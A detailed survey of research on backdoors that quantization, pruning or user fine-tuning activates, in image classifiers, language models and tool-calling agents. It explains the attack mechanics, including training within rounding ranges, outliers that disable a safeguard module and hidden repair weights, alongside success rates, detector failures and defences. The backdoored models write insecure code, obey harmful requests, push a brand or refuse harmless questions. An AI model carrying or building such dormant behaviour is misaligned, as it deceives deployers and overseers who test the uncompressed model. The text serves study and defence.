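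To estimate what share of each layer the pruning tool will remove, the attacker first trains a clean classifier and runs the tool on it. The attacker then trains the backdoored model with those shares, using the same two-part loss with a pruned copy in place of the rounded one, and runs the tool again. If the new shares differ too much from the estimates, the attacker trains another model with the new shares. The first attempt was usually good enough. The exception was a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, in the standard version, where repeating the process raised the attack's success rate from 73.1% to 98.2%.

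With 30% of the model pruned, the distilled version's average success rate ranged from 89.5% to 99.4% across the six combinations of classifier and image dataset. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by at most 2.3 percentage points, except for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, where it fell by about four. A deployer would probably accept either loss as a normal effect of pruning.

An attacker may not know how much the deployer will prune, so Tian and colleagues trained another set of models with three pruned copies at every step, one at 30%, one at 50% and one at a random level between them. The attack's success rate stayed above 89% across that range, except for the traffic-sign VGG-16 pruned at 30%, where it was 65%. Models prepared for exactly 30% often lost their backdoor quickly at other levels. The attack also worked when the pruning tool measured filter size differently.

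All these results assume that the deployer does not retrain the model after pruning, which favours the attacker. Pruning tools often retrain the model to recover lost accuracy, but Tian and colleagues considered only deployers who skip this step, arguing that many lack the original training data. That is reasonable for a downloaded model, but the experiments provide little evidence about deployers who do retrain. Ma and colleagues mention a 2022 pruning attack called RIBAC, and researchers have since extended pruning attacks to language models.

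### What the detectors found

Tian and colleagues tested the uncompressed models with two backdoor detectors. For each class, Neural Cleanse looks for the smallest patch that would make the model assign images to that class. It treats an unusually small patch for one class as a sign of a backdoor. Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD) is a classifier trained to distinguish backdoored models from clean ones. Tian and colleagues trained it on 4,096 example models, half clean and half backdoored, for each combination of architecture and image dataset.

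The table shows the share of backdoored models each detector caught with its threshold set to flag at most 10% of clean models. The figures are averages over the six combinations for the distilled version of the attack.

| Detector | Ordinary backdoor | Prepared for quantization | Prepared for pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 87% | 17% | 28% |
| MNTD | 72% | 43% | 32% |

Neural Cleanse was little better than random guessing at detecting the quantization attack. MNTD did better, and a repository that ran it would have caught a fair number of the backdoored models. Each combination had only five backdoored and ten clean models, so the percentages are imprecise.

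An inactive backdoor does not explain all of MNTD's misses. On the traffic signs, MNTD rated models with the standard attack as cleaner than genuinely clean models. Tian and colleagues then trained models with simulated compression but no backdoor, and these received the same low scores, apparently because compression during training had changed the patterns that MNTD relied on. The distilled version of the attack removed this effect, so on the traffic signs MNTD caught its models more easily, even though distillation was meant to make them stealthier. For quantization attacks, distillation therefore gave little protection against MNTD and considerably reduced reliability, although it did help against Neural Cleanse.

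Tian and colleagues recommend testing the model in its compressed form. When they ran MNTD on their quantized CIFAR-10 models, it separated backdoored from clean ones almost perfectly for two architectures and well for the third. But Ma and colleagues found that MNTD did no better than chance on their quantized models, and that Neural Cleanse flagged a backdoor in only four of nine cases. They suggest that MNTD fails because an 8-bit model's raw outputs are whole numbers between −128 and 127, unlike those of the models it was trained on. They also built a variant of their backdoor whose trigger works only on images from one class. It succeeded 97.5% of the time after quantization, and none of the four detectors they tried detected it before or after quantization.

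Defences can also miss ordinary backdoors in quantized models. In *Quantization Blindspots*, Pandey and Ye (2025) tested five defences on 8-bit image classifiers with such backdoors. None of the defences detected the backdoors, although the attacks still succeeded more than 99% of the time. It still makes sense to test the deployed form of a model, because the backdoor is at least active there, but a clean result from a detector designed for full-precision models is weak evidence of safety.

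### Attackers who do not control the training

In the designs so far, the attacker trains the model and publishes it. Hong and colleagues also tested an attacker with less control, in federated learning, where many participants train a shared model on their own data and send updates to a central server. They simulated 100 participants training an AlexNet on CIFAR-10, with five controlled by the attacker. The five behaved normally for about 2,000 rounds, then sent updates calculated with the backdoor loss. Within 350 rounds, attack success in the 4-bit version rose from 20% to 81%, while at full precision it stayed below 20%.

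Huynh, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Data Poisoning Quantization Backdoor Attack*, reduced the attacker's role further. Their attacker only supplies doctored training images and knows nothing about the model that the victim will train on them. Because the attacker can't control the loss, they can optimize only the trigger. A small network generates the trigger pattern, and the attacker trains it in alternation with a surrogate for the victim's model. They tested the attack on CIFAR-10, photographs of celebrities' faces and ten ImageNet classes. An honest publisher who trains on the doctored images can therefore release a model with a dormant backdoor.

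A recent paper, *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks and its Applications*, considers backdoors that low-rank compression activates. Low-rank compression replaces a large matrix of weights with the product of two smaller matrices, which only approximates the original. The approximation error activates the backdoor, as rounding error does in quantization.

The two-step design has had the most influence outside image classification. *Mind the Gap* (2025) groups it with later attacks on language models, which follow the same two steps.

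## Language models that turn malicious when quantized

Egashira and colleagues adapted the two-step design to language models in 2024 with only modest changes. The biggest difference was that an attacker could hide almost any behavior that fine-tuning can teach, rather than only wrong labels as in an image classifier. Examples include leaving security holes in code, advertising a brand and refusing harmless questions.

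### The three stages

The attacker fine-tunes a model on examples of the malicious behaviour, mixed with ordinary examples that preserve its general abilities. After this first stage, the model is malicious both at full precision and when quantized.

In the second stage, the attacker quantizes this model and calculates the rounding range of each weight. These ranges hold only while the scales stay fixed, so the attacker freezes the largest weight in each block, which sets that block's scale.

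The third stage trains the malicious behaviour out of the full-precision model with good examples, such as secure code or helpful answers. The method, projected gradient descent, checks every weight against its range after each training step:

w ← clip(w − η × g, lower end, upper end)

Here g is the gradient, which shows how the error changes with the weight, and η sets the size of the step. The clip operation moves any value outside the range back to the nearer end. In the earlier 8-bit example, a weight of 0.304 had a range from 0.295 to 0.305. If a training step would raise it to 0.312, the software sets it just under 0.305 instead. Because every weight stays within its range, the finished model quantizes to exactly the malicious model from the first stage.

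Without the limits, the same repair on StarCoder-1b, a small code-writing model, also removed the behaviour from the quantized versions. With them, the full-precision model was at least 53 percentage points more secure than any quantized version, and the repair took 84 minutes instead of 66. Egashira and colleagues dropped the penalty that Ma and colleagues had placed on changes to the quantized weights. Restoring it widened the gap to only 57 points and increased the repair time to 41 hours.

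An attacker who publishes a model can't know which format a user will pick. Hugging Face's software offers three that need no sample texts: LLM.int8(), which uses 8 bits, and the 4-bit formats NF4 and FP4. The attacker can calculate a range for each format and train inside the overlap. In the simple formats of the earlier example, a weight of 0.274 has an 8-bit range of 0.265 to 0.275 and a 4-bit range of about 0.272 to 0.454, so it can move only between 0.272 and 0.275. The overlap is never empty, because it always contains the malicious model's own weight. But each added format can shrink it and leave less room for the repair.

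### What the quantized models did

For the attack on code, Egashira and colleagues used a training method that normally makes secure code more likely and vulnerable code less likely. They reversed these goals in the first stage and restored them in the third. For the advertising attack, they trained on 5,200 answers that mention McDonald's, and for the refusal attack, on 5,200 that decline harmless requests. They then tested each model on 1,500 ordinary instructions.

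The table gives the percentage of code completions in which an automatic analyser found no vulnerability, of replies that mention McDonald's, and of instructions the model refused with an excuse. Each attacked model was made to misbehave in all three quantization formats.

| Measure | Model | Before the attack | Attacked, full precision | LLM.int8() | FP4 | NF4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure code | StarCoder-1b | 64.1 | 79.8 | 23.5 | 25.7 | 26.6 |
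| Secure code | StarCoder-3b | 70.5 | 82.6 | 2.8 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Secure code | StarCoder-7b | 78.1 | 77.1 | 12.7 | 19.3 | 16.1 |
| Secure code | Phi-2 | 78.2 | 98.0 | 18.5 | 17.9 | 22.2 |
| McDonald's | Phi-2 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 43.4 | 35.7 | 45.3 |
| McDonald's | Gemma-2b | 0 | 0.13 | 74.5 | 74.7 | 65.9 |
| McDonald's | Phi-3 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 72.3 | 46.7 | 51.2 |
| Refusals | Phi-2 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 24.9 | 23.4 | 29.3 |
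| Refusals | Gemma-2b | 0.20 | 0.73 | 25.9 | 39.1 | 30.5 |

A version of StarCoder-3b trained for this attack wrote secure code 82.6% of the time at full precision and 2.8% of the time after quantization with LLM.int8(). At full precision it was more secure than the original model, which might lead a careful user to prefer it. On HumanEval, a standard test of programming ability, the quantized version scored 19.8% against 20.2% for the original, so this test would not have revealed the attack. The security tests covered only the four kinds of Python vulnerability that the training had targeted, so the percentages don't measure the security of the model's code in general.

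Phi-3's safety training before the attack did not protect it. However, safety training mainly teaches a model to decline harmful requests, and an attack that makes the model name a restaurant chain hardly tests that. Later work tested harmful requests directly.

### Ranges that usually hold: the attack on GGUF

Programs such as llama.cpp and Ollama mainly use k-quants rather than the three formats in those experiments. K-quants are a family of GGUF formats with names such as Q4_K_M, in which the digit is the approximate number of bits per weight. Hugging Face hosted more than 70,000 k-quant models by 2025, according to *Mind the Gap*.

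A k-quant splits the weights into groups of 256 and each group into 8 or 16 sub-blocks. Within a sub-block it represents each weight x by a small whole number q:

x ≈ scale × q + offset

The 3-bit and 6-bit versions leave out the offset. The software starts from a simple scale and rounds the weights to whole numbers, then calculates the scale and offset that make those numbers best fit the original weights. It repeats this from slightly different starting scales and keeps the best fit, counting errors in important weights more heavily. It then rounds the scales and offsets to save space, and uses these final values to round the weights once more.

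Every weight in the sub-block therefore influences the scale, so freezing all the weights that affect it would leave none to train. Suppose a sub-block held only the weights 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3, which round to 3, 2 and 1. With no offset and equal importance, the best-fitting scale is the sum of x × q divided by the sum of q², or 4.0 / 14 ≈ 0.286. If the middle weight rises to 0.55, the scale becomes 4.1 / 14 ≈ 0.293, and all three dequantized values change even though the largest weight is the same.

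*Mind the Gap* gives up the guarantee and uses ranges that usually preserve the quantized result. In these error-based ranges, a weight may move only between its original value and its quantized value, so training can reduce its rounding error but never increase it. In the simple 8-bit format, the weight of 0.304 could move between 0.300 and 0.304, while its exact range is 0.295 to 0.305. A weight lies on average about a quarter of a step from its rounded value, so error-based ranges should be about a quarter as wide as exact ones. In the paper's results, they were between a quarter and a third as wide where both could be calculated.

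The attacker still freezes the largest and smallest weights in each sub-block, along with whole sub-blocks that determine how the software rounds the group's scales and offsets. That leaves about 75% to 82% of the weights free to change. A small change in one sub-block's scale then often rounds back to the same stored value, and about 80% of the weights keep their quantized form. In the Q5_K_M format, a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion weights mentioned McDonald's in 84.6% of its replies with both kinds of freezing, compared with 1.7% without freezing.

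Covering several formats at once can leave a weight no room to move. For example, if one format rounds 0.304 down to 0.300 and another rounds it up to 0.363, the two error-based ranges meet only at 0.304. *Mind the Gap* therefore widens the narrow ranges, assuming that a weight very close to its rounded value has some room on both sides. The table shows the results, in percent, for Llama 3.1 models prepared for nine formats together.

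| Format | Secure code | McDonald's | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 100.0 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| Q2_K | 23.1 | 25.1 | 26.6 |
| Q3_K_S | 11.3 | 23.9 | 21.1 |
| Q3_K_M | 27.3 | 57.9 | 24.6 |
| Q3_K_L | 25.0 | 62.1 | 31.7 |
| Q4_K_S | 44.4 | 79.1 | 24.0 |
| Q4_K_M | 36.1 | 77.1 | 23.4 |
| Q5_K_S | 36.7 | 85.9 | 22.6 |
| Q5_K_M | 32.6 | 82.7 | 22.1 |
| Q6_K | 30.8 | 55.9 | 23.5 |

The largest gaps between full precision and a quantized version were 88.7 points for secure code, 85.0 for advertising and 30.1 for refusals. The advertising attack's success rate ranged from 24% to 86%. Preparing a model for a single format sometimes made the attack much more effective, raising the advertising rate from 25.1% to 48.5% in Q2_K and from 55.9% to 80.5% in Q6_K.

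The paper also tested harmful requests on four small models with safety training. At full precision, the attacked models complied with at most 15% of the requests, and two of them were safer than the originals. After quantization to Q4_K_M, three complied with more than 90% and the fourth with 75%.

The attacks had mixed results against other methods that optimize the rounding. GPTQ, which uses sample texts, reduced the secure-code rate of an attacked Qwen2.5 model from 96.0% to 42.6%. HQQ, which uses no sample texts, reduced it from 88.4% to 13.0%. The advertising attack failed under both methods, and the brand appeared in little more than 1% of replies. Perhaps a general tendency to write insecure code survives partial damage to the prepared weights better than a tendency to name one brand.

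### Outliers that switch off a safeguard

*Widening the Gap* (Zhan, Egashira and colleagues, 2026) describes a different attack, which does not depend on keeping the quantized weights unchanged. It exploits the way a very large weight, called an outlier, affects the others in its block. In the earlier 4-bit example, the largest weight was 1.27, the step was about 0.18, and a weight of 0.304 became 0.363. If the largest weight is 12.7 instead, the step grows to 12.7 / 7 ≈ 1.8, and every weight smaller than about 0.9 in size rounds to zero, including the 0.304. An 8-bit block has much finer steps, so the outlier would have to exceed about 77 for the same weight to round to zero.

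An attacker can use quantization to disable a chosen part of a model. *ReQOR* (2026), a paper on repairing attacked models, describes the procedure. The attacker trains most of the model to behave maliciously and one module to suppress that behaviour, then inserts outliers into one of the module's weight matrices. At full precision, the module still suppresses the malicious behaviour. Quantization rounds most of the weights surrounding the outliers to zero, which disables the module and lets the malicious behaviour through. Pruning has activated backdoors in image classifiers in a similar way, by removing the filters that suppressed them.

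The attacker no longer needs to predict how each weight will round. The attack only requires a format that sets its scale by the largest weights, as many do. Zhan and colleagues report high success rates in three attack scenarios against GPTQ, AWQ and GGUF's I-quants, which use sample texts to reduce the error in the signals between layers. They say earlier attacks consistently failed on such methods. This is slightly overstated, given the 53-point gap in secure code under GPTQ, although the advertising attack did fail there.

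*ReQOR* used the official code to rerun the outlier attack in nine configurations under 8-bit quantization, NF4 and FP4. The attack worked in eight of them, with an average success rate of 68%. This supports the basic mechanism, but only in simple formats that the range-based attacks could already exploit. *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026) considers another use for outliers. An attacker who expects the victim to attempt a repair plants large weights in every layer to make the rounding error harder to correct.

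### Training that pushes the two answers apart

Range-based attacks have also become stronger through better training. In ordinary fine-tuning, the attacker makes the harmful answer more likely without directly making the harmless one less likely. *Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks* does both, with this loss in the first stage:

loss = max(0, 0.9 × H − 0.9 × B + 20) + 0.01 × H²

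H is the cross-entropy of the harmful answer and B is that of the benign answer, and a lower value means a more probable answer. The first term pushes B above H until the two are far apart, and the second term keeps H low. In the repair stage, the attacker swaps H and B and restricts the weights to their ranges as before.

The attack works best with both terms. In an advertising attack on a Llama model with a billion weights, the first term alone gave a success rate of zero, because training can satisfy it by making both answers unlikely, as long as the benign one is even less likely. The second term alone gave 27% to 45%, depending on the format and the repair. Using both gave 76% to 83%.

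The paper compared its method on Llama-3.2-3B with two earlier ones, the original three-stage attack and the attack in *Durable Quantization Conditioned Misalignment Attack on Large Language Models* (Dong and colleagues, 2025). The second was designed to survive fine-tuning by the user, which could otherwise push weights out of the prepared ranges before anyone quantizes the model. The figures show the spread of success rates across LLM.int8(), FP4 and NF4.

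| Attack | Refusals | Harmful requests | Advertising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egashira and colleagues | 18–25% | 82–89% | 23–25% |
| Dong and colleagues | 17–25% | 74–78% | 20–25% |
| Contrastive training | 63–73% | 94–96% | 69–76% |

Across all four models, which had between 1 and 3 billion weights, the best rates were 86.0% for refusals, 97.7% for harmful requests and 92.4% for advertising. The margin over the original attack may be somewhat overstated. That attack reached 36% to 75% for advertising in the original paper's experiments on other models, so it may have been poorly suited to Llama-3.2-3B or needed more tuning. The harmful-request test also counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase, such as "I am sorry", as a success, even if the answer was useless.

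### Agents that call tools

A language model used as an agent produces tool calls, which are structured instructions that other software carries out, such as searching the web or sending a payment. Liu and Yan (2026), in *AGENTQ*, found that the original three-stage attack transferred badly to agents. The hidden behaviour appeared after quantization, but the agent lost much of its ability to produce valid calls. It made about five calls where one was expected, and a deployer would quickly reject such a model.

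Liu and Yan attribute this to training that altered every layer, including those the agent needs to format its calls. They confined the malicious training to small added matrices in roughly the first two-thirds of the layers, then merged the matrices into the model. They also limited the repair to some of those layers and kept the weights where the ranges for 8-bit, NF4 and FP4 quantization overlap.

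The experiments covered six models with 1.5 to 9 billion weights, from the Qwen3.5 and Hammer2.1 families, on three tasks. In the first, a phrase in the user's request should make the agent call a diagnostic tool chosen by the attacker. In the second, the agent should copy an identifier into an otherwise correct call, and in the third it should recommend a particular travel company. These attacks need both quantization and a trigger in the input. At full precision, the success rate was zero for every model and task. After quantization, it ranged from 0.76 to 1.00 when using the most successful of three formats in each case. The most successful format varied, so the attacker's success rate could be lower with the format a deployer chooses.

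The attack still impaired the agent's normal tool use. On one Qwen3.5 model in NF4, the attacked agent picked the right tool 94% as often as the original. It made exactly the expected call only 73% as often as the original, compared with 31% for the direct version of the older attack. The agent made too many calls in 22% of ordinary cases, averaging 1.8 where one was expected.

To test the attack in practice, Liu and Yan loaded the same weight file into two servers, one at 16-bit precision and the other in NF4. They asked each agent to calculate the return on an investment, with no trigger in the request. In all ten runs, the 16-bit agent called the investment calculator and stopped, while the NF4 agent made the same call and then called the diagnostic tool nine times with invented identifiers.

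That result contradicts the benchmark, where no model called the diagnostic tool without the trigger. However, the benchmark's trigger-free cases did not offer the agent that tool, whereas a real deployment would probably list all its tools every time. In another experiment, which hid the trigger in the result of a tool call, the quantized agent misbehaved in all 30 runs with the trigger and none of the 30 without it, so the need for a trigger depends on the set-up. An agent that misbehaves on ordinary requests is more dangerous, but nine unexplained calls in a row would be easier to notice in a log.

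In a small test of other formats, the range-based attack succeeded 87% of the time under AWQ and never under GPTQ. AWQ sets its scales using sample texts and then rounds each weight independently, so keeping the weights in their ranges still mostly preserves the malicious version. GPTQ rounds weights one after another and adjusts the remaining ones to compensate for each error. A weight's final value then depends on other weights, so the repair changes the outcome even though every weight stays in its range. The malicious model from before the repair still misbehaved under GPTQ, so only the repair, which hides the behaviour, had failed.

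### When the user picks another format

Dardini and colleagues measured what happens when an attacker prepares a model for one quantization format and the user chooses another. They mainly tested English-to-Ukrainian translation, using two models with about 1.2 to 1.3 billion weights, NLLB-200 and M2M100. They trained the models to swap friend and enemy in military messages, then removed this behavior at full precision. Before quantization, neither model swapped any of the terms tested. After quantization, NLLB-200 swapped 56% of them in LLM.int8() and 82% in NF4, while M2M100 swapped 83% in LLM.int8() and 85% in NF4.

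In a separate experiment, the attacker prepared only for 8-bit quantization.

| Model | 8-bit | NF4 | FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB-200 | 84.0% | 46.3% | 5.1% |
| M2M100 | 86.4% | 5.5% | about 6% |

NF4 and FP4 both use 4 bits, but more than half of NLLB's backdoor survived in one and almost none in the other, so the number of bits alone is a poor guide to whether an attack will transfer. Dardini and colleagues also tested a format they call INT4, but its results match FP4's in all four models they studied, so the two may not be independent tests.

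Leaving some weights out of the repair can improve transfer. When Dardini and colleagues excluded the layers that convert words to numbers and back, NLLB's rate in NF4 rose from 46% to 72%, with almost no change at 8 bits. M2M100's rate rose only from 5.5% to 7.3%.

These figures come from artificial conditions. Another language model generated the messages from templates, and their repetitive wording may have made the swap easier to learn. Each result comes from a single run, and the two experiments give quite different 8-bit rates for NLLB, 56% and 84%. In three of the four cases in the first experiment, quantization also lowered the model's score on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, by more than five points, a drop that someone carefully comparing the two versions might have noticed.

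A second case involved political slant in summaries by two small models. Quantization moved the summaries to the right by up to 0.33 on a classifier's scale from 0 to 1. Part of that shift arose because the attacker had repaired the full-precision models with left-leaning texts instead of neutral ones, which pushed them to the left.

### Obstacles outside the laboratory

The largest model in these experiments has 9 billion weights. People run models of that size on their own machines, so the results are relevant to local use, but they don't show how the attack would work on models with 70 billion weights or more. The computing time required is unlikely to stop a determined attacker. Checking the ranges added only 18 minutes to the repair of StarCoder-1b, and the contrastive method took about seven minutes on eight data-centre processors for one pass of each training stage on a billion-weight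 model.

Getting people to adopt the model may be harder. The attacker needs their fine-tuned version to stand out among many others on a public site, and none of these experiments measured whether users would choose it. Some attacked models do have a selling point, such as Llama 3.1's rise from 71.5% to 100% on the code-security test. With GGUF, the attacker also needs somebody else to convert the model, which may not happen unless the model is popular.

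An attacker could avoid much of this work by uploading a malicious quantized file directly, which would count as an attack by the party that does the quantizing. Hiding the behaviour in the full-precision model is worth the extra effort when somebody inspects that version first, or when users trust an honest third party to quantize it. In the second case, the attacker's name does not appear on the malicious quantized file.

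Attackers have less need to know which quantization format will be used than they did in 2024. An attacker can prepare one model to turn malicious in three common formats or nine k-quants, and attacks that use outliers can work against quantization methods that defeat range-based attacks. Covering several formats usually makes the attack somewhat less reliable, and quantizing to a format the attacker didn't plan for can still remove the backdoor almost completely.

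Success rates are also a poor guide to how long an attack would go unnoticed. Users would soon notice a chatbot that mentions McDonald's in three replies out of four, or one that refuses a quarter of harmless questions. Insecure code can go unnoticed in a product for years because it usually runs correctly. Dardini and colleagues point out that testing the exact quantized models would have exposed the behaviour in every one of their experiments, but they knew which words to look for.

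## Language models that turn malicious when pruned or fine-tuned

An attacker targeting simple quantization can calculate exactly how far each weight can move without changing the quantized model. This calculation is not possible for pruning or fine-tuning, because whether pruning removes a weight depends on how it ranks against other weights, and fine-tuning uses training data the attacker has never seen. The attacker therefore has to predict how the user will change the model, and experiments since 2025 show that a rough prediction is often enough for the attack to work.

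### Hiding the repair in weights that pruning removes

In the pruning attack of Egashira and colleagues, the attacker knows which pruning methods vLLM offers, but not which method, amount or sample texts a user will choose. The attacker runs sample texts through the model and ranks the weights by their Wanda scores, then trains malicious behaviour into the top half while freezing the rest. The attacker then trains harmless behaviour back into the model by changing only the lowest-ranked 1% or 5% of weights. In the published model, these low-ranked weights cancel the malicious behaviour. Pruning removes them and leaves the malicious weights in place.

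For example, suppose a layer has four weights and a harmful request sends a signal of 1 to each, so the layer's output is the sum of the weights. The model refuses if the output is negative and complies if it is positive. Because the signals are equal, Wanda ranks the weights by absolute value.

| Stage | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 | Output | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
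| Original | −0.60 | 0.50 | −0.10 | 0.05 | −0.15 | Refuses |
| Malicious training | −0.50 | 0.65 | −0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 | Complies |
| Repair, then publication | −0.50 | 0.65 | −0.10 | −0.08 | −0.03 | Refuses |
| User prunes a quarter | −0.50 | 0.65 | −0.10 | 0 | 0.05 | Complies |
| User prunes half | −0.50 | 0.65 | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | Complies |

Pruning the original layer would not have this effect, as it would still refuse with a quarter or half of its weights gone.

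The attacker could also have hidden the behaviour by leaving weight 4 at 0.05 and changing weight 3 to −0.22, which gives an output of −0.02. But if a user pruned only a quarter of the weights, weight 4 would be removed and the repair would remain, so the layer would keep refusing. Confining the repair to the lowest-ranked weights makes the attack work for more users. It also limits how large the repair can be, because a weight that grows too much rises in the ranking and may survive pruning.

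### What the pruned models did

The experiments covered magnitude pruning, Wanda and SparseGPT, the three pruning methods in vLLM. Magnitude pruning ranks weights by size alone. SparseGPT uses a score closely related to Wanda's, but it prunes block by block and adjusts the remaining weights to keep the layer's outputs close to their earlier values. Wanda and SparseGPT can also remove exactly two of every four neighbouring weights, a pattern called 2:4 that some processors run faster.

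The table gives the lowest and highest attack success rates, in percent, among five models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Egashira and colleagues left out magnitude pruning at 50% because it severely damages even untampered models.

| Pruning | Harmful requests | Refusals | McDonald's |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0–9.3 | 0.5–2.1 | 0.1–1.1 |
| Magnitude, 20% | 89.3–95.7 | 92.7–97.0 | 61.5–94.3 |
| Wanda, 20% | 87.3–96.3 | 91.1–95.2 | 27.3–75.5 |
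| Wanda, 50% | 80.7–93.0 | 95.5–98.4 | 96.6–99.5 |
| Wanda, 2:4 | 63.7–79.7 | 63.2–98.8 | 62.5–96.1 |
| SparseGPT, 20% | 22.0–92.7 | 25.1–78.8 | 1.7–24.9 |
| SparseGPT, 50% | 36.0–89.3 | 44.6–98.7 | 9.4–62.1 |
| SparseGPT, 2:4 | 19.3–70.7 | 18.7–57.7 | 4.7–34.7 |

Pruning alone can weaken safety training, so the attacked models' compliance with harmful requests should be compared with that of untampered models. An untampered Mistral model complied with 43.7% of the requests before pruning and 70.0% after 2:4 pruning with Wanda. The attacked version complied with 79.7% after the same pruning, which is only modestly higher. After 2:4 pruning with SparseGPT, the attacked Llama 3.1 complied with 19.3% and the untampered one with 18.7%, so the attack made almost no difference. The advertising results are easier to interpret because untampered models almost never mentioned McDonald's, pruned or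 not.

The amount of pruning mattered most for advertising. After 20% pruning with Wanda, some models named the brand in fewer than half of their replies, but after 50% pruning every model named it in at least 96%. *All-in-One* (Zhan, Egashira and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of pruning levels with a different attack, which prepares one model for several kinds of compression. Its Llama 3.1 model named the brand in 2% of replies after 10% pruning, 47% after 20%, and 98% after 30% or 50%. Light pruning may therefore leave a backdoor inactive, but it also saves little memory.

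The pruning attack also worked on larger models than those tested in the quantization experiments. A Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion weights complied with 1.0% of harmful requests before pruning and about 90% after the pruning method Wanda removed either 20% or 50% of its weights.

### A prediction instead of a guarantee

Pruning is less predictable for the attacker than simple rounding, because the user's pruning method may keep some of the weights that hide the malicious behaviour. It also removes many other weights, which could weaken that behaviour.

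Egashira and colleagues accurately predicted which weights pruning would remove. They ranked the original model's weights using ordinary web pages and pruned the attacked model using Wikipedia articles, but pruning still removed at least 91% of the repair weights in every test and more than 99% in most.

However, removing nearly all the repair weights did not always fully activate the behaviour. When Wanda pruned 20% of a Gemma model, it removed 99.6% of the repair weights, but the model mentioned McDonald's in only 41.7% of its replies. The few repair weights that remained may have had a disproportionate effect. The repair raises the pruning scores of the weights it changes, so the weights it changed most are probably the most likely to remain.

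At 20% sparsity, SparseGPT removed 99.5% of the repair weights from the Llama model, but the pruned model named the brand in only 9.1% of its replies. SparseGPT adjusts the remaining weights to reproduce the outputs of the unpruned model, which was harmless, so the adjustment probably restores part of the repair.

This suggests a defence, which Egashira and colleagues tested by giving SparseGPT sample texts in which a model refuses harmful requests. At 50% pruning, three models' compliance with harmful requests fell from between 36% and 89% to at most 3.7%, while their scores on ordinary benchmarks fell by three to four points. The same texts barely helped with Wanda, which uses them only to rank weights, and compliance stayed above 86%.

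Restoring the repair weights after pruning also worked, reducing compliance to 14% or less, but a user doesn't know which weights those are. When Egashira and colleagues estimated them from the published model, compliance stayed between 34% and 75% in five of six cases. Fine-tuning a pruned Qwen model on general instructions did not remove the behaviour. Adding an equal share of refusals to the training data brought compliance close to zero within five steps, but a user would have to know or guess what the attacker had hidden. Quantizing the pruned model made little difference.

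When the user's software sets one weight's final value based on others, an attacker can predict that the malicious behavior will activate but can't be certain. This is true of some quantization methods as well as pruning. Attacks on k-quants rely on ranges that usually hold, and GPTQ adjusts the remaining weights much as SparseGPT does when pruning.

### Simulating the user's training

People often fine-tune a downloaded model on their own examples, such as medical questions or computer code. Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Watch your steps*, used this training as the activating step. The attacker looks for weights at which the model is harmless, but from which ordinary training leads to malicious behaviour. The attack minimises this quantity:

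loss = a × D(θ) + b × M(θ after simulated training) + c × M(θ + noise)

θ stands for all the model's weights. D measures how much the model's answers differ from those of a harmless reference model, and M is the cross-entropy of the malicious answers. The numbers a, b and c set the weight of each part.

For the middle part, the attacker copies the current model and trains the copy for 50 steps on Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers. The attacker calculates which small change to the trained copy's weights would make malicious answers more likely, then applies that change to the original weights. This shortcut assumes that changing the weights before training changes the weights after training by the same amount. An exact calculation would have to trace the effect of every weight through all 50 steps, which would take far more computing resources.

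The noise helps the attack work when the actual fine-tuning differs from the simulated training. In a Llama model with a billion weights, it raised the advertising rate after medical fine-tuning from 11.9% to 40.1%. With noise but no simulated training, the rate was 0.2%.

The table gives attack success rates, in percent, before fine-tuning and after 2,000 steps on each of four public datasets. Gloaguen and colleagues did not test refusals on the medical data because its answer format made the replies hard for the grading model to judge.

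| Behaviour | Model | Before | General instructions | Code | Maths | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McDonald's | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.3 | 0.1 | 11.3 | 27.5 | 48.3 |
| McDonald's | Phi-2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 47.2 | 65.3 | 43.8 |
| Refusals | Llama-3.2-1B | 1.8 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 25.2 | – |
| Refusals | Phi-2 | 4.6 | 6.0 | 8.7 | 21.7 | – |
| Harmful requests | Llama-3.2-3B | 3.1 | 55.5 | 89.9 | 94.7 | 92.1 |
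| Harmful requests | Llama-3.2-3B, untampered | 4.4 | 11.0 | 42.7 | 24.2 | 22.5 |

Harmless fine-tuning weakens safety training even without the attack, as the last row shows, but the attack made the loss far greater. The success of the advertising and refusal attacks depended heavily on the fine-tuning data. Gloaguen and colleagues attribute the failures on general instruction data to its plain, helpful answers, which train the model against both behaviours.

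Conflict may not be the whole explanation. A separate test of the advertising attack used the medical, code or maths data in the simulation instead of Alpaca. Each time, the attack worked worst on users who trained on the same dataset the attacker had simulated. Simulating training on Alpaca gave the best results on the other three datasets, so the attacker gains nothing from knowing the user's data in advance.

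### How much depends on the user's settings

Gloaguen and colleagues' figures suggest that the attack is less robust to the user's choices than they claim. With settings close to the defaults of Hugging Face's training software, the smaller Llama model mentioned McDonald's in 12.7% to 43.6% of replies, depending on the dataset. When they changed one setting at a time, three of the nine alternatives, including training for five times as long, kept the rate above 10% on two of the three datasets. With the other six, the rate was below 9% on all three.

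Doubling the learning rate, for example, cut the attack's success rate after medical fine-tuning from 43.6% to 0.6%. Using LoRA, which trains only small added matrices, cut it to 8.8%. Even so, an attacker who publishes a widely used model needs only some users to keep the default settings.

The preparation makes the model somewhat worse. In the advertising attack, Phi-2's score on ARC, a test of science questions, fell from 76.3 to 66.5. An attacker could compensate by making the model good at an uncommon task. Gloaguen and colleagues prepared a Llama model with 3 billion weights that beat its untampered counterpart on a test of Galician, 48% to 42%. After medical fine-tuning, the prepared model named McDonald's in 92.3% of its replies.

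Nobody has shown that the method works on large models. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the simulated training requires a lot of computation and that the experiments only covered models with up to 3 billion weights.

A tester can also expose the behaviour without fine-tuning the model. Quantizing the smaller Llama to 4 bits raised its advertising rate from 0.3% to 91.8%, although 8-bit quantization had no effect. Adding enough random noise to the weights raised the rate to 99.1%. Both checks need little compute, but Gloaguen and colleagues tried them only on this model and behaviour. Neither check helps a tester who doesn't know what to look for in the answers.

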